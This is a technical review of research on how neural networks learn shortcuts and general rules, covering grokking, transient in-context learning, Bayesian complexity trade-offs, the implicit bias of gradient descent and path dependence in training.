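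A theoretical study of a similar task, where the shortcut is not part of the rule, found that the shortcut hinders the network from learning the rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are long strings of bits. The label is the parity of the first two bits, which is whether they differ. The third bit is a shortcut that usually matches the label. Training draws new examples at every step, so the network cannot rely on memorising the examples where the shortcut fails.

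They prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Large margins on the examples that fit the shortcut then slow all further learning, and the part of the network that detects the rule stays small. If the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero quickly enough as the strings get longer, the trained network classifies almost every example that fits the shortcut correctly and almost every exception incorrectly. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn the rule if there were no shortcut.

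The proof does not cover a fixed share of exceptions, such as 10%. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule in a separate group of neurons and also keeps the shortcut. Exceptions can therefore lead a network to learn the rule without help from the shortcut.

In all four of Chou and Hoang's main tasks, the shortcut comes from one of the numbers in the sum, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could add to each sequence a sixth symbol that matches the label in 90% of cases but is not part of the sum. If two-layer models still found the rule more often than with balanced data, that would support the gradient explanation. If the advantage disappeared, it would be more likely that the models had learned something useful from the original shortcuts.

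### Capacity and weight decay

Chou and Hoang attribute the difference between one and two layers to capacity. In a one-layer model, the shortcut and the rule compete for the same parameters, and 90% of the examples support the shortcut. A second layer adds other parameters in which the rule can develop.

The effect of depth reversed on a task where the label was the remainder of the sum after division by 3 and the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number. One-layer, one-head models did best, with 15 successes out of 30 when the shortcut was right half the time. Two-layer, one-head models had none under the same conditions, and no two-layer setup had more than 8. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for the reversal and call the capacity threshold the least portable of their findings.

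The difficulty of the rule also matters. In a smaller experiment, the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, and each setup was trained with ten seeds. All ten two-layer, two-head models learned the parity of the sum at every level of shortcut accuracy, including 50%, so a model that can find the rule directly does not need an informative shortcut. Among the one-layer, one-head models, 5 of 10 learned the rule when the shortcut was 50% accurate, 8 at 70% and 1 at 90%. A moderately reliable shortcut may have helped these smaller models learn the rule, and a very reliable one may have prevented them from learning it.

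Weight decay affected whether a model kept the rule after finding it. On the original task at 90%, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4 hardly changed how many two-layer, two-head models reached the rule (23 versus 21). But 15 of those 21 later fell back almost to shortcut performance, and only six kept the rule. Some two-layer models also regressed at 0.1, so although 23 out of 30 found the rule at some point, fewer may have ended with it.

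In the grokking experiments, weight decay usually favoured the general rule because that rule needed a smaller weight norm than memorising did. Here, weight decay may favour the shortcut. If following the largest number takes much smaller weights than adding all five, a strong penalty on the weights could outweigh the loss from being wrong on a tenth of the data. Confirming this would require comparing the weight norms of the two solutions.

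### Full batches and small batches

Networks trained on images can also learn the shortcut before the rule. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In one class 90% of the digits were red, and in the other 90% were green. The networks learned to use colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit's shape only later. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour, while using smaller batches made them rely on it less.

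Li and colleagues use a model from evolutionary game theory to explain the effect of batch size. Each training example is a player whose strategy is to strengthen either the part of the network that detects digits or the part that detects colour. The player's payoff is the fall in that example's loss, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

The payoffs depend on what the other examples do. Take a network that has so far trained mostly on colour, with training intensities of 0.4 for colour and 0.02 for digits, and let the two parts interfere with each other at a strength of 0.5. Li and colleagues' formulas then give these payoffs, up to a constant factor:

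| Strategy of the example | When the update strengthens the digit part | When the update strengthens the colour part |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Colour | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The examples all do best if every one of them uses the digit strategy, but an example that uses it alone does badly. With full-batch training, every update averages over the whole dataset, so the digit strategy does better than the colour strategy only if at least 57% of the examples already use it. Occasional random switches could push the share past 57%, but moving the population from digits to colour takes fewer switches, so in the long run it ends up at colour.

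Small batches change this because the mix of strategies varies from one batch to the next. Each example earns 1.18 in a batch where all the examples use the digit strategy, and 0.59 in a batch where they all use the colour strategy, so the digit strategy can spread from a small cluster. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, full-batch training favours the shortcut and mini-batch training favours the intended rule.

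The theory depends heavily on the assumption that the network already contains two separate parts, one that recognises the digit and one that recognises the colour. It can therefore address which part grows, but not how a network acquires the rule in the first place. It also assumes, rather than derives from gradient descent, that strategies with higher payoffs spread. To support the assumption of separate parts, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a trained network with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Three of the 32 neurons were enough to recognise digits, and a different one was enough for colour. This shows that the two features were separable in that layer at the end of training, but not that they developed separately.

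In their direct comparison, batch size made a small difference. Networks trained with full batches and with batches of 128 all reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about zero. On test images with the same colour pattern, accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones. A network that used only colour would have scored 90%, missing the 10% of images whose colour didn't match their digit. Both networks had learned a good deal about the digits, because even if all their errors fell on those images, the full-batch network got about 71% of them right and the small-batch network about 81%.

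Since both networks fit all the training data, this comparison comes closer to testing the endpoint claim than Chou and Hoang's experiment does. It suggests that batch noise can influence which perfectly fitting solution training reaches, though an accuracy gap of one percentage point is weak evidence for two opposite outcomes. Very small batches also don't seem necessary for training to replace a shortcut, since Chou and Hoang's models found the rule with batches of 4,096, a quarter of their training set.

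### How many exceptions it takes

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) varied the share of exceptions over a wider range. They added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 photographs, using one colour for each of the ten classes, and tested the trained networks on photographs without borders.

| Border matches the class in | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
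| 50% of training images | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

The drop between the last two rows is by far the largest. When 5% of the images had the wrong border, the network learned enough about the objects to correctly classify more than half of the test photographs. With no exceptions, it performed at chance, even after 200 epochs. These results are from the end of training, so they do not show whether the networks trained with 5% exceptions first relied on the border and then changed, or learned both features together.

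Truong and Truong also propose a general law for how long a network stays with a shortcut. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction at each step, so moving from a solution with squared norm $V_{\text{sc}}$ to one with a smaller squared norm $V_{\text{st}}$ should take a time proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. On their own image data, the delay did not scale with $1/\lambda$ as the law requires. The paper is also inconsistent about which solution has the larger norm. Its definition gives the shortcut the larger one, but its explanation of why networks find the shortcut first gives it the smaller one. And the theory assumes that the shortcut fits all the training data. In these experiments, the border alone does so only at 100%, where the network never left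 it.

### When the exceptions disappear

For the intended rule to last, the training data may have to keep including examples where the shortcut fails. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, overlaid a texture on each CIFAR-10 photograph and trained networks in two stages. In the first stage, they varied how often the texture matched the photograph's class. In the second, the texture was a highly reliable guide to the class. The conflict test paired each object with the texture of a different class.

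After a first stage in which the texture matched the object's class only 10% of the time, the chance rate, networks named the object correctly in 30.5% of conflict images and gave the texture's class in 6.8%. When the texture had matched 75% of the time, these figures were 8.8% and 74.7%. One epoch of the second stage removed most of the advantage that unreliable texture had given the first group. Those networks' accuracy on conflict images fell to 4.7%, and they chose the texture 82.7% of the time. After 48 epochs, networks from every starting condition chose the texture every time.

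The first group had not learned to recognise the objects well, so the second stage did not replace a solution that already worked. In a simpler experiment with textured digits, the network had learned the task better before the second stage. A small convolutional network first trained on textures that matched the digit 25% of the time still got 63.3% of the conflict images right after one epoch of shortcut-rich training, compared with 3.2% for a network whose textures had always matched. Park and colleagues conclude that making a shortcut unreliable early in training reduces or delays reliance on it, but that the benefit lasts only if the shortcut stays unreliable later in training.

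## Can a general solution be learned first and then lost?

Transformers can use examples in a prompt to do a task without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. They can also recall what training stored in their parameters, which is called in-weights learning. Suppose a prompt shows a symbol with the label 7, then shows the symbol again without a label. A model can copy the 7 from the prompt. If the symbol always had the label 7 in training, the model can also recall the label without using the prompt. Copying is more general because it still works when a prompt introduces new labels.

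In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on a task the models could solve in two ways. Each sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, then a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it instead.

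The test for in-context learning used two characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so memorised labels didn't help and guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling.

An earlier study with the same settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so the ability looked permanent. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. The training data stayed the same throughout, unlike in ungrokking, where a network loses a rule after experimenters shrink its training set.

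Adding layers did not reliably prevent the fading. Adding more characters or making some moderately more common than others slowed it. Penalising the weight norm worked best, keeping in-context learning going for as long as the experiments ran. This suggests that copying needs a smaller weight norm than memorising 1,600 labels. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning still faded, but no memorised solution replaced it, much like the temporary successes under strong weight decay in the parity task.

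If a smaller weight norm means a simpler solution, these models learned the simple solution first and then lost it. This would count against the endpoint claim only if copying fitted the training data as well as the memorisation that replaced it. Copying got every training label right, but Singh and colleagues suggest that it could not reach as low a loss as memorisation. Attention always gives some weight to irrelevant parts of the prompt, so the model may never give a copied answer as high a probability as a memorised one.

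### What replaces in-context learning

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports the same fading in a smaller, two-layer transformer. Each prompt contained two labelled characters from a set of 12,800. The model did not end with pure recall, because it did barely better than chance when the right label was missing from the prompt. But it chose the right label over the other one 98.7% of the time when both were present, even though the right label was attached to the wrong character.

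The final strategy is therefore a hybrid, in which the model recalls which label belongs to a character but needs to find that label in the prompt. A conflict test swapped the two labels in the prompt, so that in-context learning would give the swapped label and the hybrid would give the label from training. The model first gave the swapped label, then mixed the two strategies between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and finally gave the label from training.

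The two strategies share the second layer, where attention heads find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output. For in-context learning, the first layer adds information about the preceding character to each label. The second layer can then find the label that follows a character like the one to be labeled. For the hybrid, the first layer stops attending to the preceding character, and the second layer finds the label that was paired with the character to be labeled during training.

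Singh and colleagues checked this by combining the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier checkpoints. Except in the earliest part of training, these combined networks behaved almost exactly as the original network had at each checkpoint. The change of strategy must therefore have happened in the first layer.

Because the strategies share a layer, learning one can help the network learn another. When the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, only in-context learning could work, and a new network got stuck on a long plateau. A network that started with the finished second layer from an ordinary run learned quickly. That layer had already been used for in-context learning, so another test used second layers from a network whose training data only the hybrid could solve. These also helped, but only if they came from checkpoints between about 10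 million and 32 million sequences. In-context learning seems to appear early partly because the slower hybrid is building a component it needs.

The strategies also compete. In-context learning appeared and then faded when the experimenters switched the hybrid-only network to ordinary data at an early checkpoint, but it never appeared when they made the switch at a later one.

A small mathematical model reproduces this mixture of cooperation and competition. Training adjusts four lists of numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, towards targets marked with a star:

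$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\|a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of another. The first layer's contribution to in-context learning is $a$, its contribution to the hybrid is $d$, and $b$ and $c$ are the shared second layer. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. $d$ takes longer to learn because it is eight times as long as $a$. In simulations, $a$ grows first, then shrinks to zero as $d$ catches up.

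The constant $\mu$ puts in-context learning at a disadvantage. Even if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are perfect, the first bracket still equals $\mu$, so only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, either strategy can bring the loss to zero, and the one learned faster stays.

This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the original data, the prompt and the question contained different drawings of the same character. Singh and colleagues used the same image in both, so the match was exact. In-context learning, the strategy learned first, then persisted in the small model and showed no sign of fading in the 12-layer model from 2023. This supports the idea that copying normally fades because its loss is slightly higher, a disadvantage that the exact match removed.

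The same competition appears in an even simpler model. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, that learned mostly along four directions in weight space. Three were used for in-context learning and one for in-weights learning. Training the model along only those four directions gave similar dynamics.

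### Estimating a pattern or recognising its source

In other experiments, the general solution clearly fits the training data less well than the solution that replaces it. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They used a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains and generated new sequences from it at every training step.

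A model can predict the next state by counting how often each state has followed the current one earlier in the sequence. This works for any chain, but the estimates are rough when the sequence is short. The model can also work out which training chain produced the sequence and use the probabilities it has memorised for that chain. This is more accurate on the training chains and less accurate on new ones.

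With 64 chains, the counting algorithm became dominant within about 1,000 steps, and the memorising algorithm then gradually took over. With 128 chains, the model's error on new chains began to rise again soon after counting appeared, but its error on the training chains did not, so the change could not be seen from the training loss alone.

Park, Lubana and colleagues reproduced a model's predictions almost perfectly with a weighted average of four algorithms. Each algorithm either counted or memorised, and used either single states or pairs of neighbouring states. Weights chosen to match the model on the training chains also predicted how its performance on new chains would rise and fall.

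The general solution was harder to reach in a larger model. When the experimenters made the model's internal representations four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains before counting appeared. They think the extra parameters made memorising faster.

### When more data favours a more complex solution

Bayesian statistics offers an explanation for why the preferred solution depends on the amount of data. A Bayesian learner does not take steps through the space of parameters. It gives every setting of the parameters a probability, based on a starting preference and on how well that setting fits the data. For a solution with average loss $L$ and effective complexity $c$, the approximate cost on $n$ examples is

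$$nL + c\ln n$$

and the learner prefers the solution with the lowest cost. Effective complexity is high if a solution works only when many parameters have particular values, and low if many of them can change without affecting the loss. As in the earlier compression argument, a small advantage in loss eventually outweighs a large difference in complexity, because the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

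Suppose a simple solution has $L = 0.10$ and $c = 5$, and a complex one has $L = 0.08$ and $c = 50$.

| Examples | Cost of the simple solution | Cost of the complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 425 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,261 | Simple |
| 22,500 | 2,300 | 2,301 | Nearly equal |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 8,576 | Complex |

The switch is abrupt because the odds between the two solutions depend exponentially on their difference in cost. The odds are about 21,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 22,000 examples, and about 3,100 to 1 in favour of the complex one at 23,000.

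If both solutions had the same loss, the simple one would have the lower cost for any number of examples. This Bayesian version of the endpoint claim allows a general solution to be lost, provided its replacement has a lower loss. But the formula can't explain grokking, where a simple solution replaces a complex one that fits the training data equally well, because the simple one should have had the lower cost from the start.

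### Bayesian transitions and training transitions

The Bayesian preference depends on the number of examples, not the number of training steps, so it stays the same even if a network takes a million steps on a fixed dataset of 1,000 examples. Comparing training steps to added examples is more natural in the Markov chain experiments, where every step uses new sequences. Even there, a Bayesian learner compares all solutions at once, whereas gradient descent has to reach the better one from its current parameters.

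Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found a case where this matters. Their network compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs the original six. It gives each number it represents a direction in a plane, and good solutions arrange these directions like the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves out one number. A hexagon includes all six, which lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048 but raises the effective complexity from 7 to 8.5.

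The theory predicted that a Bayesian learner would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When the researchers sampled parameter settings according to their Bayesian probabilities, the switch came between 600 and 700. They then trained networks with SGD on 1,000 examples, at which point a Bayesian learner should prefer the hexagon, but never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon. The two solutions may be too far apart in parameter space, or separated by a region of high loss.

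The SGD runs did pass through other solutions in order of falling loss and, as far as the researchers could measure, rising complexity. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker connection: every transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart, but not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

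How quickly a network learns each solution can also determine which one it reaches. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied Markov chains and found that a circuit for counting pairs of states formed only when there were more than about 94 training chains. With fewer, the model memorised the chains without first forming this circuit. When they slowed the circuit's learning without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. The solutions and their losses stayed the same, so a Bayesian preference could not explain the change.

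Their explanation is that each circuit receives a gradient in proportion to its share of the output, so a circuit with a small early lead learns faster and increases its lead, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better. When the number of chains was close to the threshold, some runs formed the counting circuit quickly and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

### Testing the trade-off in transformers

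In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested whether loss and complexity explain when a general solution is lost. Each prompt gave examples of a noisy linear rule with eight hidden coefficients. The general solution uses ridge regression to estimate the coefficients from the prompt alone. The memorising solution compares the prompt with the rules used in training and averages those that fit.

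The outcome depended on the number of rules in the training data. With very few, the transformers memorised from the start. With 16 to 128, they first moved towards ridge regression and then towards memorising. With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended.

These results broadly match the trade-off. More rules make the memorising solution more complex. They also reduce its advantage in loss, because a large collection of rules covers the possibilities almost as well as the general method. Carroll and colleagues estimated complexity by making small changes to a trained network's parameters and measuring how much the loss rose. The estimate for memorising increased with the number of rules and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary general solution began to appear.

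The complexity estimates have two weaknesses. They come from networks at the end of training, so networks trained on many rules had to stand in for the temporary solution. The estimate for memorising also unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 rules, perhaps because the networks had memorised only approximately. In addition, the theory predicts that networks should always memorise eventually, but above the threshold they never did. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether those networks lacked capacity, needed more training or were following a different principle.

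Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a formula that predicts a transformer's outputs throughout training. After $N$ steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the loss of memorising is and $\Delta K$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. They estimated complexity from the compressed size of the code and data that each solution needs, raised to a power $\beta$. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were fitted to the transformers' behaviour. The formula's predictions closely matched the outputs in three kinds of task, including on training runs that had not been used for fitting. In linear regression, for example, it explained 97% of the variation on average.

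Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time at which memorising overtakes the general solution:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving the advantage in loss would make the general solution last four times as long. Adding tasks to the training data raises $\Delta K$ and lowers $\Delta L$, so the formula predicts that the time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. Experiments confirmed this, though the two longest runs did not match the predicted times. Wider models behaved as if they had a smaller penalty for complexity, and they memorised more.

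The close fit supports the trade-off as a description of what transformers do. It does not explain why they favour simple solutions, because Wurgaft and colleagues built that preference into the formula. They found that the formula worked less well without it.

A general solution could in principle last forever if the advantage of memorising were small enough. In the Markov chain task, Gibson and colleagues found that the time before memorising replaced the general solution grew steeply with the number of chains, and they estimated that it would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. They suggest that the network cannot reliably store and recognise more chains than that. They extrapolated the estimate from shorter delays, since no experiment can show that a network will never change.

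### A general solution as an unfinished one

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether losing a general solution requires two competing circuits. They studied kernel regression, whose features are fixed in advance, on the linear regression task. Kernel regression cannot form circuits, but with more data it first learned to handle new rules and then became worse at them.

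The general solution can be learned first and then lost because it is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one. The model first learns the average of the training rules. It then learns to estimate a rule from the examples in the prompt, which also works for new rules. Finally, it learns finer statistics of the particular rules in the training set, which shifts its predictions towards rules it has already seen. Image classifiers similarly learn averages and covariances before higher-order statistics. On this account, the general solution is what the model has learned before it finishes fitting the training data.

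Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers trained on 256 rules. They kept the number of rules the same but changed the rules to remove the first higher-order statistic that a model could use to memorise them. These transformers kept the general solution throughout training. When Turnbull and Simon instead reduced that statistic to 30% of its usual size, memorising began later than normal but still replaced the general solution. The number of rules therefore matters partly because a larger random sample has fewer accidental patterns for the model to learn.

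This result shows that a general solution can disappear simply because training continues to improve the fit. It does not rule out competition between circuits, which Singh and colleagues demonstrated in a different task by exchanging layers.

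## How long does the first solution last, and what does it leave behind?

Whether a transformer still has its general solution at the end of training can depend on when someone stops the run. The stopping point also matters when a theorem identifies the solution that a network must eventually reach, because the network may not get close to it in a real run. An early solution can also leave traces in a network that has since learned another one. Path dependence is the degree to which the final network depends on the route taken in training, and not only on the data and the training objective.

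### A limit that training barely approaches

The limit of training is best understood for a linear classifier trained without weight decay on linearly separable data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin for a given norm, regardless of where they start.

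An example with a large margin $m$ pushes on the weights with a strength of about $e^{-m}$. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins supply nearly all of the push, and they determine the final direction. But their push also fades as their margins grow, so after $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the smallest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$. Since $\ln(t^2) = 2\ln t$, halving the error requires squaring the number of steps. The error at step 1,000 is halved by step one million and halved again by step one trillion.

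For example, suppose the only training input is $(1, 0)$, with a positive label, and the weights start at $(0, 2)$. The second coordinate is always zero in training, so the second weight stays at 2. With the loss $e^{-m}$, which is close to the logistic loss once an example is fitted, the first weight grows as $w_1 = \ln(1+t)$. The largest-margin direction ignores the second coordinate, so $w_2/w_1$ measures how far the classifier is from that direction.

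| $t$ | Loss | $w_1$ | $w_2/w_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 27.6 | 0.07 |

In the limit, the classifier gives a positive label to any new input whose first coordinate is 1. It gets $(1, -4)$ right from about $t = 3{,}000$, but it gets $(1, -10)$ wrong until about $t = 485$ million. Prieto and colleagues found a rounding error that stops learning once the right answer's score is roughly 16 ahead. That error could end the run at about $t = 9$ million, when the classifier still gets $(1, -10)$ wrong.

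The theorem of Morwani and colleagues describes the limit of training and not any particular epoch, which restricts what we can conclude from it about a real network.

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, but the validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. Validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because larger weights made the remaining mistakes more confident. Of the epochs they list, epoch 50 had the lowest validation loss, although its validation error was still 12.4%. Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss can therefore select one from long before the limit matters.

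The slow rate depends on the training method. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites a proof that with much larger steps, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, so doubling the number of steps halves it. Weight decay can also shorten the delay, as it does in grokking. A different optimiser may not approach the same limit. On a simple dataset, Adam fitted every example but had not reached the largest-margin direction after 2 million epochs.

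### How long the starting weights matter

Das and colleagues' image classifiers show the same problem in a deeper network. With slow SGD and batches of 128, average test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points between starting scales, although the networks fitted the training data from every scale. Training for 5,000 epochs left this spread almost unchanged, but those runs used a constant learning rate and there was only one per setting. Changing the training method had a much larger effect than training for longer.

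| Training method (300 epochs) | Spread, batches of 16 | Spread, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, penalty on weight norm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

A standard tuned recipe removed the effect. It combined SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and random changes to the training images. With batches of 128, the networks with the smallest and largest initial weights both reached about 94.2% test accuracy.

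The pair of weights $u$ and $v$ in a linear network helps explain why slow SGD preserves the effect of the start. With very small steps, the equations given earlier for $u$ and $v$ keep the imbalance $D = u^2 - v^2$ constant:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = 2uv(s-uv) - 2uv(s-uv) = 0$$

If $s = 1$, a run with $D = 0$ ends at $u = v = 1$, while a run with $D = 3.75$ can end at $u = 2$ and $v = 0.5$. Both solutions fit the data perfectly and further training changes neither, but the second has more than twice the squared weight norm of the first.

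Real training takes steps of a finite size $\eta$. In this model, each step multiplies the imbalance $D$ by $1 - \eta^2(s-uv)^2$, so at a learning rate of 0.001 and an error of 1, it removes one millionth of $D$. Random batches can keep $D$ shrinking by making the error fluctuate, and smaller batches make it fluctuate more. Weight decay shrinks $D$ directly, at a rate proportional to $\eta\lambda$. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so the terms proportional to $\eta$ no longer cancel, and $D$ changes in proportion to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$.

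Das and colleagues add up these effects over all the steps of a run, which gives three cumulative clocks:

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{\text{decay}} = \lambda\sum_k \eta_k, \qquad T_{\text{adapt}} = \sum_k \eta_k$$

Here $b$ is the batch size and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. The first clock measures the effect of batch noise, the second the effect of weight decay or a weight-norm penalty, and the third the effect of optimisers such as Adam.

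Epochs are the wrong unit because one pass through the data can remove much more of the starting point's effect in one run than in another. If we ignore learning-rate decay, slow SGD with batches of 128 advances the first clock by only 0.0007 in 300 epochs and 0.012 in 5,000. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, the clock reaches 4.7 in 300 epochs. The slow run would need about 1.9 million epochs to reach the same value.

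The second clock explains why the strength of the penalty matters so much. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a penalty of 0.001 advances the clock to 0.94, and the spread was still 17.4 points. A penalty of 0.005 advances it to 4.7, and the spread was 0.9 points. Acting alone, the penalty would shrink a leftover part of the starting weights to 39% of its original size in the first case and to 1% in the second.

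When Das and colleagues plotted the effect of the starting scale against the appropriate clock, the curves for five batch sizes roughly lined up. They proved how the clocks behave only for small linear networks, and all their experiments used one family of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The experiments varied the scale of the starting weights, not which solution the network learned first. A recipe that removes the effect of the starting scale may therefore still preserve an early shortcut.

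In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured path dependence by making tiny changes to the weights during training. Early changes reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards different minima of the loss, but later changes had rapidly diminishing effects. They compared the networks' weights and internal activity, and tested whether the loss rises along the path between two networks' weights. Large differences on these measures need not mean that the networks use different features. For example, Scimeca and colleagues' networks preferred colour from all ten random starting points.

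### A shortcut that stays after the network learns the rule

Learning the intended rule does not always remove the shortcut. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained two-layer networks on strings of bits. In one task, the intended rule was the parity of ten bits and the shortcut was the parity of four others. The shortcut was right in 90% of examples. Training used new examples throughout, so the networks could not memorise the exceptions.

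The networks learned the shortcut first and the rule later, using separate groups of neurons. The shortcut neurons kept their large weights on the four shortcut bits, while other neurons gradually developed large weights on the ten rule bits. Preliminary evidence from LaBonte and Muthukumar suggested the same separation on a similar task. Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the rule perfectly, even when the shortcut was right in 99% of examples.

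The shortcut delayed learning of the rule. Qiu and colleagues' calculation agrees with the earlier one for Chou and Hoang's task. When the share $r$ of examples that fit the shortcut is 0.9, the push towards the rule is 36% as strong as it would be without a shortcut, and at $r = 0.99$ it is 4% as strong. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the delay was small until the shortcut's reliability passed a threshold, then grew sharply. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the rule slowed learning of the rule.

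After a network had mastered the rule, Qiu and colleagues retrained only its last layer to report the shortcut's answer. If the shortcut had been highly reliable in training, the retrained layer could still report its answer even after the network had trained much longer on the original task with a penalty on the weights. But a shortcut that had been right only about 60% of the time became harder to recover as the network learned the rule.

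The loss function helps to explain the difference. Suppose the rule contributes $\gamma_c$ to every example's margin, while the shortcut adds $\gamma_s$ when it is right and subtracts $\gamma_s$ when it is wrong. The average loss is then

$$L = r\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\big) + (1-r)\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\big)$$

For each value of $\gamma_c$, some value of $\gamma_s$ gives the lowest loss:

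| Shortcut right in | Best $\gamma_s$ before the rule is learned ($\gamma_c = 0$) | Best $\gamma_s$ at $\gamma_c = 2$ | Best $\gamma_s$ at very large $\gamma_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.92 | 2.30 |

The shortcut remains useful because it is usually right, so it adds confidence to more answers than it weakens. Qiu and colleagues write that the best $\gamma_s$ goes to zero as $\gamma_c$ becomes infinite, but their formula gives a different limit. For large $\gamma_c$, the loss is close to $e^{-\gamma_c}\big(r e^{-\gamma_s} + (1-r)e^{\gamma_s}\big)$, which is lowest at

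$$\gamma_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

This is half the shortcut's original contribution, so the argument for persistence is stronger than they suggest, at least if the two groups of neurons stay separate.

A shortcut can persist without changing any answers. If the rule contributes 10 and the shortcut 1.1, the rule determines the answer even when the shortcut favors a different one. But the shortcut could determine the answer on an unusual input that only weakly activates the rule's neurons.

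This separation also explains why retraining the last layer can reduce reliance on a shortcut. The experimenter freezes the rest of the network and trains a new last layer on balanced data, where the shortcut is right half the time ($r = 0.5$). The best $\gamma_s$ is then zero, so the new layer gives less weight to the shortcut neurons and more to those that already compute the rule. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining helped most early in training, when the network's confidence in the rule was still low.

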